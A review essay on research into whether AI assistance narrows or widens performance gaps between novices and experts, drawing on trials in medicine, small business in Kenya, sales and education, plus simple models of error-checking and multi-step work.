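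People with no medical training gained nothing from a medical chatbot in a large randomized trial. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems written by doctors, such as one about a student who develops a terrible headache at the cinema. Participants had to say which conditions might be responsible and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

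Some participants consulted one of three language models. The rest used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant an internet search or their own knowledge. When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%.

People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases, significantly worse than the control group. They chose the right action in less than 44.2% of cases, which was no better than the control group.

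The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up at each stage.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer to the full description | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's messages in a conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The first loss happened because the models often didn't get the information they needed. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out important details, and only seven of those users added more symptoms later. A doctor would ask about the missing symptoms, but a patient may not know which ones matter. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which steered the model away from other possibilities.

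The models made mistakes too. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. Users were therefore only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

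The trial may understate what people can do with chatbots when they are ill. Participants acted out a written scenario for £2.25, whereas someone with a real headache can describe it first-hand and has more reason to keep asking questions. The models also date from 2024. A newer model that asks better questions could recover much of the first loss, and one that gives a clear answer could reduce the second.

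Testing a model alone can be a badly misleading way to measure how much AI helps amateurs. Simulated users only partly solve this problem. When Bean and colleagues had another language model play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Its results also failed to predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

### Do experienced doctors lose skill?

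AI could also narrow the gap between novices and experts by making experts worse when they work without it. The main evidence is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. It covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced polyp-detection software.

The researchers looked only at colonoscopies that the doctors did without AI. In the three months before they started using the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648. The doctors may have come to rely on the software to draw their attention to polyps.

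The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so a seasonal change or a different mix of patients could have caused some of the fall. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss of skill would last.

The Norwegian trial found no such loss. Experienced doctors found polyps in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the margin of error also allows for a fall of about 5 percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

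The Norwegian trial also counted only polyps of at least 5 mm. In an earlier randomized trial that Sánchez describes, detection software helped doctors find more adenomas, mainly small ones, including many of 5 mm or less. If doctors who get used to the software stop noticing the smallest polyps, the Norwegian measure could miss much of the decline.

The worry about trainees is that they will never develop the skill. The little evidence available is more encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with detection software later performed better colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. But the study included only six doctors and used existing records, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

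People can also learn from AI without using it at work. Tschandl and colleagues noticed that their classifier relied heavily on the surrounding skin to identify actinic keratoses, rough patches caused by sun damage. People tend to look only at the patch itself. After the researchers taught medical students to check the surrounding skin for sun damage, the students correctly diagnosed 47.3% of these lesions, up from 32.5%.

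## When does AI widen the gap between strong and weak performers?

The best evidence that AI can widen skill gaps comes from Kenya, where small-business owners could ask an AI adviser anything and had to decide which suggestions to follow. The stronger businesses seem to have gained, while the weaker ones did worse. AI can also widen gaps when it takes over the easy part of a job, or when some people use it more often or more skilfully than others.

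A widely quoted 2024 paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, claimed that an AI tool had helped a company's top materials scientists most. The paper is not reliable evidence, because the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where its author had been a doctoral student, announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the data or the findings.

### Business advice in Kenya

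*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized controlled trial with 640 owners of businesses such as poultry farms, fast-food stalls and internet cafés. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been running the business for a year. About half of the owners could use WhatsApp to message an adviser built on GPT-4. The others received a standard business training guide. Only one person later mentioned the guide when describing changes to their business.

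The adviser answered each question with three to five practical suggestions, and owners could type a number to learn more about one of them. The researchers had instructed it to tailor its advice to Kenya, so it would suggest family loans or local savings groups instead of venture capital to an owner who needed capital. Owners' questions ranged from hatching chickens to dealing with bankruptcy.

Otis and colleagues combined each owner's reported revenue and profit into one score. They surveyed owners three times before the trial and four times in the two months after it began. The half with higher scores before the trial counted as high performers and the rest as low performers. High performers therefore had more successful businesses, but often only a year or so of experience.

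On average, the adviser had no clear effect. Low performers' scores fell by 0.09 standard deviations, or about 8% of revenue or profit, with a margin of error from a loss of 0.03 to a loss of 0.15. High performers' scores rose by 0.19, or about 15%, but the margin of error ran from a loss of 0.02 to a gain of 0.38, so the harm to weaker businesses is better established than the benefit to stronger ones.

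*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the version published in *Management Science*, estimates a loss of nearly 10% for low performers. It is more tentative about high performers, who "may have benefited by over 15%". The difference between the two groups is a little over 0.20 standard deviations, down from 0.27 in the working paper.

Regression to the mean can't explain this result, because the researchers compared owners with and without AI separately among high and low performers. Nor can biased reporting easily explain why low performers with the AI adviser reported lower earnings. Owners reported their own earnings, and those with the adviser may have overstated them to please the researchers, but that would make AI look better for both groups.

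Effects also varied widely among both high and low performers. Otis and colleagues used a statistical model to sort owners by how much each was likely to gain. High performers made up about two-thirds of the half with the larger predicted gains and low performers the other third, so a weak business was far from certain to suffer.

### Why did the weaker businesses do worse?

In their February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues thought the result arose because low performers had asked for help with harder problems. They rejected this explanation in later versions, after a more detailed analysis of the messages in which the two groups' questions and the advice they received looked much the same. Imas still gives the earlier explanation.

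| | Low performers | High performers |
|---|---|---|
| Asked at least one question | 88.2% | 84.2% |
| Average messages sent | 18.6 | 15.5 |
| Average words per question | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Average suggestions received | 21.5 | 25.6 |
| Increase in owners who mentioned working with the AI | 1.8 points* | 10.8 points |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The topics were similar too. Otis and colleagues trained a program to predict from an owner's messages whether the owner was a low or high performer. It was right 49.2% of the time, slightly less often than if it had always picked the larger group, and it did no better with the adviser's replies. Only 275 owners used the adviser, so the program could have missed subtle differences, but it probably would not have missed one group asking much harder questions.

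Low performers didn't ignore the advice. In both groups, owners later tended to describe the changes they had made using words from the adviser's replies, even after the researchers accounted for words in the owners' own questions.

High and low performers acted on different suggestions from the AI. Among low performers without AI, 39% mentioned discounts or advertising when describing recent changes to their businesses, and AI access raised that share by 11.8 percentage points. High performers with AI described more specific changes. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, gives the examples of an internet café that began renting out gaming accessories and a car wash that started selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

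Generic advice can cost a small business money. If a shop buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100, a 10% discount halves the profit on each sale from 20 shillings to 10, so the shop has to sell twice as many to earn the same total profit. A good business owner might see this at once, but the suggestion to lower prices sounds sensible to someone who doesn't.

Otis and colleagues think high performers were better at telling which suggestions suited their business. They contrast their trial with experiments where the AI's output was nearly all good or, as in the consulting case that GPT-4 got wrong, nearly all bad. The Kenyan owners received both good and bad ideas, so their results depended on which ones they chose.

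This explanation is plausible, but the researchers developed it after seeing the main result. They show that low performers with AI talked more about discounts and advertising, but this doesn't establish that these changes caused the losses. Money may also have mattered, since gaming accessories and backup power cost something upfront and a business that is already doing well can more easily afford them. If so, some low performers may have recognised the better ideas but been unable to carry them out.

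It is also unclear how far the result applies to current AI. The trial ran in 2023, owners had only about five minutes of training, and 80% had never used generative AI. A newer model might prevent some of the losses if it prompted owners for their costs before suggesting a discount. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that people need some expertise to use AI advice well, and that human coaches may be able to provide some of that expertise. He thinks a few changes to the AI adviser could make it helpful to most owners.

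### Three different results in sales

AI helped the strongest salespeople most in one experiment, mid-ranked salespeople in another, and the least experienced in a third, and the three experiments used AI for very different purposes.

*From Mundane to Creative*, by Luo, Jia and colleagues, describes an experiment at a company that sold credit cards by phone. A chatbot handled the scripted opening of each call and passed only the customers who seemed interested to a human seller, who then tried to persuade them. The chatbot gave the sellers no advice, so the experiment shows what happens when AI takes over part of a job rather than helping someone do it.

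*When and How Artificial Intelligence Augments Employee Creativity* (Temple University's Translational Research Center, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 3,144 customers to sellers with or without a chatbot and divided the 40 sellers into a more skilled and a less skilled group. They measured creativity by how often sellers successfully answered questions that the chatbot was not trained to answer. Sellers with the chatbot were about 2.3 times as successful on this measure and sold nearly twice as many cards.

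Both more and less skilled sellers did better with AI, but the more skilled gained more. In interviews with 28 sellers, the more skilled said they had more energy for difficult customers and came up with new sales scripts. The less skilled found the work stressful, because the easy and uninterested customers had gone and most of those left asked hard questions.

The gap in sales could have grown even if nobody had become more creative. Suppose a strong seller persuades one in five interested customers and a weak seller persuades one in ten. If each speaks to 10 interested customers a day, the strong seller makes two sales and the weak seller makes one. If the chatbot raises this to 20 customers each, they make four and two, so the gap grows from one sale to two.

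The same arithmetic may explain why less skilled sellers felt less successful even though their results improved. They could fail in a larger share of their conversations and still sell more cards because they spoke with more interested people. But the study had only 40 sellers, so if the researchers split them evenly by skill and by access to the chatbot, each combination had only about ten people.

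Luo, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Coaches for Sales Agents*, found that middle-ranked sellers benefited most from an AI coach that analysed their conversations with customers and suggested improvements. According to the researchers' summary, *Coaching Sales Agents?* (2020), they randomly assigned 429 sellers at financial technology companies to either the AI coach or a human manager. Middle-ranked sellers improved much more with the AI, while the bottom and top ranks gained little from it.

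The researchers think the weakest sellers gained little because the AI gave them more feedback than they could take in, and the strongest gained little because they disliked being taught by a machine. Comparing only the top and bottom ranks could have made the AI coach look hardly better than a manager for anyone. At Alibaba, too, AI use had its biggest effect on speed among the middle fifth of support workers.

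The study compared AI coaching with coaching by managers, so it can't show how much each rank of seller would have gained from the AI compared with no coaching. The top sellers may have learned a lot from the AI but just as much from their managers.

Who benefited depended on how the company delivered the feedback. In a second experiment, with 100 bottom-ranked sellers, performance improved substantially when the AI coach gave less feedback. In a third, with 451 sellers from the bottom and top ranks, managers passed on the AI's feedback in person. Both groups did better than with either the AI coach or a manager alone, and the bottom group now gained more than the top.

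Dang and Nguyen cite a 2024 field experiment in which AI narrowed the performance gap among online sales staff, with inexperienced staff gaining nearly six times as much as experienced staff.

### Is skill at using AI a kind of expertise?

In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan argue that skill at using AI matters more than knowledge of the subject. They define this skill as asking precise questions, checking the answers, and improving the results over several rounds.

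In one study, 179 students at Texas A&M University, most of them engineering undergraduates, spent at least three hours a day for three days learning how large language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, while others could use anything except language models. Those with ChatGPT averaged 56% on a final exam, compared with 48% for the others.

Students' skill at using AI significantly predicted how much they gained from ChatGPT, but their grades and prior knowledge of the subject did not. Students who started with little knowledge benefited more than the rest if they were good at using AI, but those who were bad at it gained much less.

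The experiment has serious weaknesses. It was small for comparing groups, so grades and earlier knowledge may matter more than it could detect. Twenty students without ChatGPT and nine with it dropped out, and the analysis covers only those who finished. The remaining students may therefore have differed in motivation or ability.

Anand and Idan also give conflicting accounts of how they measured skill at using AI. They list it among the things students rated for themselves beforehand, but later say they inferred it from behaviour and did not ask students to rate it. Self-ratings may partly reflect confidence. If the researchers instead judged students by how they worked with ChatGPT during the study, fast learning itself might have made some students look more skilled.

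Someone can be an expert at using AI and a novice at the subject they are asking about, but the two kinds of skill tend to go together. In the Texas experiment, skill at using AI had a correlation of 0.46 with scores on the first knowledge test, so each accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other.

Some of the skill in using AI probably carries over between subjects. A person who has learned to give background, ask follow-up questions and request sources can do so in law or in chemistry. Checking the answer depends more on knowledge of the subject. A good user of AI who knows nothing about medicine can look up a suggested dose, but an experienced doctor may see immediately that it is wrong.

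Two findings support the view that AI skill can't fully replace subject knowledge. Students who knew almost nothing at the start seemed to get no extra benefit from ordinary use of ChatGPT, although this analysis was exploratory. Anand and Idan suggest that learners need some knowledge of the subject to know what to ask and to notice when an explanation is incomplete. In Kenya, owners who had used ChatGPT before the trial did not gain significantly more from the adviser than those who hadn't, though prior use is only a crude measure of skill.

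Other people can supply some of the missing skill. Anand and Idan gave one group of novices a list of the important topics and a recommended order for studying them. Their results varied less than those of other novices using ChatGPT. The list helped them decide what to ask, which is difficult for someone who doesn't yet know what the subject covers.

How people question AI also seems to affect what they learn, as it did in Shen and Tamkin's experiment with developers. Overall, developers with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz than those without it, according to Anthropic.

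### Who uses AI when nobody assigns it?

Trials usually give AI to everyone in one group, and many also teach participants how to use it. Outside trials, people choose whether to use AI, how often, and for what. A tool that narrows gaps in a trial can therefore widen them in practice if stronger performers are more likely to use it.

Suppose AI raises a novice's output by 20% and an expert's by 10%. In a trial where everyone uses it, the novice gains more. But if only 30% of novices use it at work, compared with 80% of experts, average output rises by 6% among novices and 8% among experts. These averages assume that people who choose to use AI gain as much from it as the others would. They may gain more, since people have more reason to use a tool that helps them.

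Trials tend to find that AI narrows the gap between strong and weak performers, while AI use in the wider economy favours people who already have advantages. Imas suggests that differences in use explain this contrast. Claude use per person is much higher in rich countries than in poor ones. A Boston Consulting Group survey found that managers used AI at nearly twice the rate of front-line workers. In the Danish records, women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to use ChatGPT for work.

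Among people in the same job, however, the less experienced often use AI more. This was true of the support workers at Alibaba, the developers at Microsoft and the newest members of GitHub. The Danish records contain both patterns. Higher earners were more likely to adopt ChatGPT, but each extra year of experience made a worker 0.6 percentage points less likely to do so, which adds up to 12 points over 20 years.

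These findings are compatible. Well-paid office workers have more tasks that a chatbot can help with than waiters or builders do, so AI use rises with pay across the workforce. Within one occupation, everyone has similar tasks, but newcomers need help with more of them. AI could therefore narrow the gap between junior and senior lawyers while widening the gap between lawyers and waiters.

People may also avoid AI for reasons that have little to do with whether it would help them. In a study of 595 Norwegian business students that Imas reviews, men were 25% more likely than women to be heavy users, and the difference was largest among the highest-performing women. Women were more likely to see AI use as cheating, and the gap in use disappeared once the researchers accounted for differences in attitude.

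Employers also influence how much workers use AI. In the Boston Consulting Group survey, 82% of employees whose leaders supported AI used it regularly, compared with 41% of those without such support. Only a quarter of front-line workers said they had that support. Imas cautions that leaders may be more supportive in companies where AI is already useful, so support may not explain the whole difference.

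In Kenya, the gap between high and low performers opened after they had received the AI's advice. Differences in who chose to use the AI do not explain it, because low performers were at least as likely as high performers to ask the AI adviser a question, and they sent slightly more messages.

A British experiment suggests that gaps between groups can persist even when researchers encourage everyone to use AI. For *No Great Equalizer*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2023) recruited 1,041 working-age adults through the polling company YouGov, encouraged about half to use ChatGPT, and told the rest not to. Everyone then improved a badly written email, assessed two opposing arguments about a universal basic income, and answered questions about a difficult text.

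ChatGPT improved average grades on all three tasks. In most cases, it slightly narrowed the differences between people in the same occupational group. But it did not narrow the gaps between occupational groups or between people with more and less education. Younger people also gained more than older ones. Relative to the average, grades became more spread out on the task of assessing the two arguments, although less spread out on the other two.

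The finding on education conflicts with the experiment in Argentina, where AI closed about three-quarters of the gap. The Argentine participants had a newer model on the same page as the task, while the British participants used ChatGPT in the summer of 2023, when many people had little practice with it. The tasks and education groups also differed, so the two experiments can't show whether the gap narrowed in Argentina because the AI was better or because it was easier to use.

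## What decides whether AI narrows or widens the gap?

Whether AI narrows or widens a skill gap depends largely on how far it can make up for what people lack, whether they notice when it is wrong, and how many steps have to go right for the work to be useful. A simple model of each factor shows why the same AI can favour novices at one task and experts at another. The numbers in these models are invented, so they can't show how large the effects are in a real job, but the studies of support workers, consultants, doctors and others can show whether the patterns are right.

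### Filling gaps

Let x be the share of a job that someone does well without AI, so 1 − x is the share they do badly. If AI makes up a fraction r of that shortfall, their performance rises to x + r(1 − x). The gain, r(1 − x), gets smaller as skill rises.

If AI removes half of each person's failures (r = 0.5), a novice with a success rate of 0.3 reaches 0.65 and an expert at 0.8 reaches 0.9. The novice gains 35 points and the expert gains 10, so the gap halves from 50 points to 25. In relative terms, though, both benefit equally, because each makes half as many errors as before.

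The Argentine experiment fits this pattern well. AI closed about three-quarters of the gap between education groups, which matches the model if r is about 0.75. The results for American support workers fit less well. The middle three fifths of workers all gained about the same, but under the model their gains should shrink evenly if skill rises evenly from one fifth to the next.

Chen and Meng (2026), in *When AI Levels the Playing Field*, propose a different model in which AI adds the same amount to everyone's output. They reason that a novice and an expert who ask for a draft get the same one, and the expert's advantage lies only in editing it. If AI adds 20 points to a novice's score of 20 and an expert's score of 60, the expert's score goes from three times the novice's to twice, but the gap stays at 40 points.

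Chen and Meng cite the support workers as evidence for this, but the results don't fit. A constant addition would have given the weakest and strongest workers the same number of extra resolved issues per hour, yet the strongest gained almost none.

In neither model can anyone get worse, though the best law students did when they used GPT-4 in an exam. Suppose instead that people move a fraction r of the way from their own level, x, to the AI's level, q, so they perform at x + r(q − x). If q is 0.6 and r is 0.5, the novice rises from 0.3 to 0.45 and the expert falls from 0.8 to 0.7. With a better AI, at 0.95, the novice reaches 0.625 and the expert 0.875. The gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25 in both cases, so the quality of the AI determines whether the expert gains or loses, but not how much the gap narrows.

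This version also fits the results for clinicians who used the skin classifier PanDerm, since their average accuracy ended up within about a point of the classifier's own. It can't explain the results for the Kenyan business owners, because the weaker group did worse and the stronger group seems to have done better.

### Catching mistakes

In Kenya, the owners had to decide which suggestions to follow. In a model of verification, the AI is right with probability a, the user would be right alone with probability h, and the user catches a wrong answer with probability d. If we assume for now that users always accept right answers, they succeed whenever the AI is right. When it is wrong, they succeed only if they catch the mistake and can solve the problem themselves. The overall chance of success is a + (1 − a)dh.

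In a hypothetical example, a novice solves 30% of problems alone and catches 20% of the AI's mistakes, while an expert solves 80% and catches 95%.

| | Alone | AI right 70% of the time | AI right 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 30% | 71.8% | 24.8% |
| Expert | 80% | 92.8% | 80.8% |
| Gap | 50 points | 21 points | 56 points |

With the better AI, the novice gains 41.8 points and the expert 12.8. With the worse one, the novice loses 5.2 points and the expert gains less than one. The gap between the same two people therefore narrows (skill compression) or widens (skill amplification) depending only on how often the AI is right.

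The novice gains more than the expert as long as the AI is right more than about 29% of the time. The threshold is this low because someone who already fails at most problems doesn't lose much by following bad advice.

People who are good at the task but careless about checking have far more to lose. Suppose someone solves 80% of problems alone but catches only 20% of the AI's mistakes. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, they succeed 74.8% of the time, which is worse than working alone. They benefit only if the AI is right more than 76% of the time.

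Some of the consultants who got the strategy case wrong were probably in this position. If GPT-4 always recommended the wrong brand, a is 0 and the chance of success is d × h. Dividing the success rate with GPT-4 (70.6%) by the rate without AI (84.5%) suggests that consultants with GPT-4 caught the mistake about 84% of the time. The same calculation gives 71% for those who also had prompt training. If GPT-4 sometimes got the case right, both groups caught a smaller share of its mistakes.

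The mammogram experiment is a better test of how verification varies with skill, because it separates right suggestions from wrong ones. Experience mattered far more when the AI's suggestion was wrong, as the model predicts if experience mainly helps people recover from the AI's mistakes.

The model fits the Kenyan results more loosely. Nobody graded the adviser's suggestions as right or wrong, so there is no value for a. A bad business decision can also lose money, whereas the worst outcome in the model is failing to solve the problem.

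#### Why novices miss mistakes

Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, argue that people can check AI output only within their own field, because without knowledge of the subject they can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. From this they predict that if AI does junior workers' tasks and the juniors check the results, firms will want fewer but more knowledgeable juniors. If AI instead helps juniors do the tasks themselves, firms can hire people who know less.

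A small experiment on data analysis supports the point about knowledge. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a technology company 30 minutes with an AI agent to build a program that predicts which employees will leave. They classed eight as experts and 12 as novices, based on self-reported experience and confidence in data science.

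The data did not record who had left, and this was stated in the instructions. Without human guidance, the AI agent tended to invent a measure of leaving from facts such as working patterns, then "predict" it from those same facts. The program appeared to be more than 90% accurate but had predicted nothing. Two experts noticed this circularity in their own programs, but none of the novices did.

Half of the novices nevertheless produced a complete working program with example results, compared with two of the eight experts. The experts spent more of their time exploring the data and questioning the AI agent's choices. Someone who counted only finished programs would conclude that AI had helped novices more.

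Experts did not always check the AI's work carefully, either. Three of the eight could explain nothing about the program they had submitted. One had split the work among several AI agents, ignored their reasoning and run out of time to look at the result. The study had only 20 participants and used a task chosen because AI tends to get it wrong, so Ma and colleagues treat their findings as ideas for larger studies to test.

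#### Who does the checking

Who benefits more can depend on who checks the AI's output. Dang and Nguyen argue that AI helps strong students most when students check the output themselves, and weak students most when a tutor checks it for them. They call the expertise a learner needs to do this checking the "judgement burden".

In the verification model, a tutor who removes mistakes beforehand raises a for everyone. If a goes from 0.7 to 0.95, the novice's success rate rises by another 23.5 points and the expert's by 6. The results for the British economics students fit this, since most of the gain from tutor-checked materials went to those with the lowest marks. But weaker students might have gained most from any extra study materials, and Dang and Nguyen acknowledge that they can't tell which explanation is right.

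#### Recognising a right answer

Users don't always accept right answers. Members of the public often overlooked the right condition when a medical chatbot mentioned it, and clinical officers in Kenya often didn't fully follow good advice.

Suppose the novice accepts only 30% of the AI's right answers and otherwise relies on their own knowledge. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, the novice succeeds 37.5% of the time instead of 71.8%. The novice's gain from using the AI shrinks to 7.5 points, less than the expert's 12.8. So even a fairly accurate AI can widen the gap if novices can't tell when to believe it.

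### Getting every step right

Many projects are chains of steps in which one failure ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is the product of the chances of success at each step. *Physical AI* (2026), a text on AI-controlled machines, gives the example of a robot that gets each step right 98% of the time but completes a 50-step sequence only about 36% of the time.

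Suppose a project has ten steps. AI raises the novice's chance of success at each step from 50% to 70%, and the expert's from 95% to 98%. A specialist has the expert's skill at nine steps and the novice's at the tenth.

| | Finishes without AI | Finishes with AI | Absolute gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.1% | 2.8% | 2.7 points | 29 times |
| Specialist with one weak step | 31.5% | 58.4% | 26.8 points | 1.9 times |
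| Expert | 60% | 82% | 22 points | 1.4 times |

AI raises the novice's chance of success at any single step by 20 percentage points and the expert's by 3. Over the whole project, however, the expert gains eight times as many points as the novice. The novice's relative gain is very large, but the novice still fails at the project 97% of the time.

Whether the novice or the expert gains more in absolute terms depends on the number of steps in the project. With these numbers, the novice gains more on projects of up to five steps, and the expert gains more on longer ones. An experiment that tests one step at a time can therefore correctly find that AI narrows the gap, even when AI widens it over the whole project.

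The specialist gains most, because failing at the tenth step wastes their skill at the other nine. The weaker they are at the tenth step, the more AI can help. If the specialist would succeed at that step only 10% of the time alone but 70% with AI, the chance of finishing all ten steps rises from 6% to 58%. Chan and colleagues suggested that people like this, experts in adjacent disciplines, might use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

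The closest real example is the marketing specialists at IG Group, who wrote nearly as well as the web analysts once they had AI. But the experiment graded planning and writing separately and did not test whether anyone could complete a chain.

#### What happens when people can try again

The advantage for experts depends heavily on whether a failed step can be retried. Suppose everyone can retry a failed step once if they notice the failure. As in the verification model, the novice notices 20% of failures and the expert 95%. A second attempt is as likely to work as the first.

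Without AI, the expert now finishes 95% of the time, so AI can add only a little, raising the rate to 99%. The novice goes from 0.3% to 5.1%, a slightly larger absolute gain, but the gap between them is still about 94 percentage points. In projects where mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot, such as a program that fails to run, experts may have less to gain from AI than the simple chain model suggests.

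AI can also make mistakes harder to notice. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models firms that let AI carry out several steps in a row and have a person check only the final output. This saves work, because checking the final output takes the same effort however many steps AI did. But each added step makes an error more likely. If AI gets each step right 95% of the time, it gets three in a row right only 86% of the time. The person checking may then have to spot a mistake AI made two steps earlier, which is probably harder for a novice than for an expert.

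Few experiments on skill and AI follow a project from beginning to end. In the GitHub data, which come closest, interactive AI agents raised the amount of code far more than the number of releases. This fits the idea that later steps limit how much gets finished. The release data don't show whether the strongest or weakest developers benefited more.

### Handing over part of the work

People can give AI the steps it does better than they do and keep the rest. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) shows that when they do, better AI can first narrow a gap and then widen it.

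In their basic model, a job has two tasks, and a worker's output is the square root of the product of their skill levels at each. Suppose a weaker worker has a skill of 4 at both tasks and a stronger worker has 9 at both. AI can do only one of the tasks, and each worker uses it once it is better than they are at that task.

| AI's skill at its task | Weaker worker's output | Stronger worker's output | Gap |
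|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 16 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| 36 | 12 | 18 | 6 |

At first only the weaker worker benefits. Once the AI is better than both workers, both use it, and the stronger worker gains more because they are better at the other task. The ratio between their outputs falls from 2.25 to 1.5 and stays there, so the gap grows again only in absolute terms.

The result changes if the better worker is bad at the task that AI takes over. A strong salesperson who writes poor emails may adopt an AI writing tool before a weaker colleague who writes well, in which case the gap grows from the start.

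Benzell and Myers list ten experiments on AI and inequality between workers. AI narrowed the gap in seven and widened it in three, which covered investment analysis, entrepreneurship and debating. They suggest narrowing has been more common because the AI in most trials was better than the weakest workers but not the strongest, and because people who are good at one kind of mental work tend to be good at others. In American data, for example, scores on the mathematical and verbal parts of the SAT, a university entrance test, have a correlation of 0.61.

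If Benzell and Myers are right, experiments in which GPT-3 or GPT-4 narrowed the gap may have the opposite result when repeated with a later AI that beats everyone at the same task. But their model assumes that people know when AI is better than they are, and they acknowledge that the results from the consultants and the Kenyan owners cast doubt on this.

#### Which tasks are left

In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) argue that automation's effect on workers depends on whether it removes the expert or the inexpert part of a job. They compare two office jobs that computers changed between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks lost routine bookkeeping and kept problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost calculations and record-keeping and were left with tasks such as counting and stocking goods.

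| | Number of workers | Typical hourly pay, after inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million to 1.11 million | $13.07 to $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million to 1.48 million | $14.30 to $12.43 |

Accounting became harder to enter and better paid, while inventory work opened up to less expert people and paid less. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because each clerk became more productive and employers needed fewer.

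Their evidence concerns pay and jobs in the era of ordinary computers, but the same reasoning applies to performance with AI. Suppose a job has an easy step, which a novice gets right 90% of the time, and a hard step, which the novice gets right 10% of the time. The novice completes the job 9% of the time. If AI takes over the hard step and gets it right 90% of the time, this rises to 81%. If AI instead takes over the easy step and does it perfectly, it rises only to 10%.

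The credit card experiment fits this reasoning, since the chatbot took over the easy part of each call and the more skilled sellers gained more.

### When AI does everything

If a user gives the AI the whole task and accepts whatever it produces, their chance of success is the AI's chance of getting it right. A novice and an expert who both do this perform equally well, so the novice gains more, and an expert who is better than the AI does worse than they would have alone.

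Skill may still matter in choosing what to ask AI for. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) distinguishes skill at carrying out an improvement from skill at spotting one. In the paper's model, AI replaces some of the skill needed to carry out improvements, which favours novices, but makes skill at spotting them more valuable.

In the model, a person keeps improving a piece of work until they can't think of anything else to change. Someone with a 50% chance of spotting each next improvement makes one on average, while someone with a 90% chance makes nine. If AI doubles the value of each improvement from one unit to two, the first person gains one unit and the second gains nine. Agrawal and colleagues therefore expect inequality to fall at first, as AI makes skill at carrying out the work less important, and to rise later, as differences in judgment matter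 more.

The position paper *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (2025) makes a similar argument, based on its authors' observations. An expert can redirect an AI system with one well-chosen hint, while a novice may accept the first answer or ask the system to redo everything. The Claude Code data, in which experts succeeded about twice as often as novices, fit this argument but can't show who gained more.

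AI may take over more of this judgment from people. An AI agent that asks about a user's aims, suggests improvements and checks its own work supplies some of it. Novices could then benefit as much as experts, even on open-ended work, if they can at least recognise a result they want.

#### AI as a helper or an independent worker

Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, find that AI that only gives advice benefits the least knowledgeable people most, while AI that can work independently benefits the most knowledgeable. Benefit here means what people earn once the whole economy has adjusted, rather than how well they do a task.

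In their model, a person's knowledge is the share of problems they can solve. Less knowledgeable people do the routine work and take the problems they can't solve to more knowledgeable people, whose time is limited.

In the model, a person who can solve 20% of problems alone can get help from an AI that can solve 85%. If the AI can only advise, there is more of it than anyone can use, so its help is free. The person then solves 85% of problems and earns 0.85 for each job they take on. If the AI can also work independently, it can earn money without the person, so its help has a price. With the values Ide and Talamàs use in their illustrations, the person's earnings fall to 0.51, which is still more than the 0.20 they would earn with no help from anybody.

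The most knowledgeable people do better with AI that works independently than with AI that can only advise, because they can put it to work. An expert who can solve every problem could support about 13 of these AI workers, stepping in only on the 15% of problems the AI can't solve. Total output is also higher with independent AI, since AI that can only advise is idle whenever nobody needs advice.

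Much depends on how capable the AI is. AI that works independently but knows only as much as an ordinary worker can make the least knowledgeable people worse off, because it competes with them and takes up experts' time. Sufficiently capable AI helps them. If AI can solve every problem that any human can, the most knowledgeable people lose because others no longer need their help.

Ide and Talamàs point out that weaker workers gained the most in experiments with AI that gives advice, so the finding may not apply to autonomous AI agents. GitHub data on autonomous agents don't show clearly which group benefits more, because the least active developers had the largest percentage gains while the most active developers added the most commits.

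### Do people add anything to what AI can do alone?

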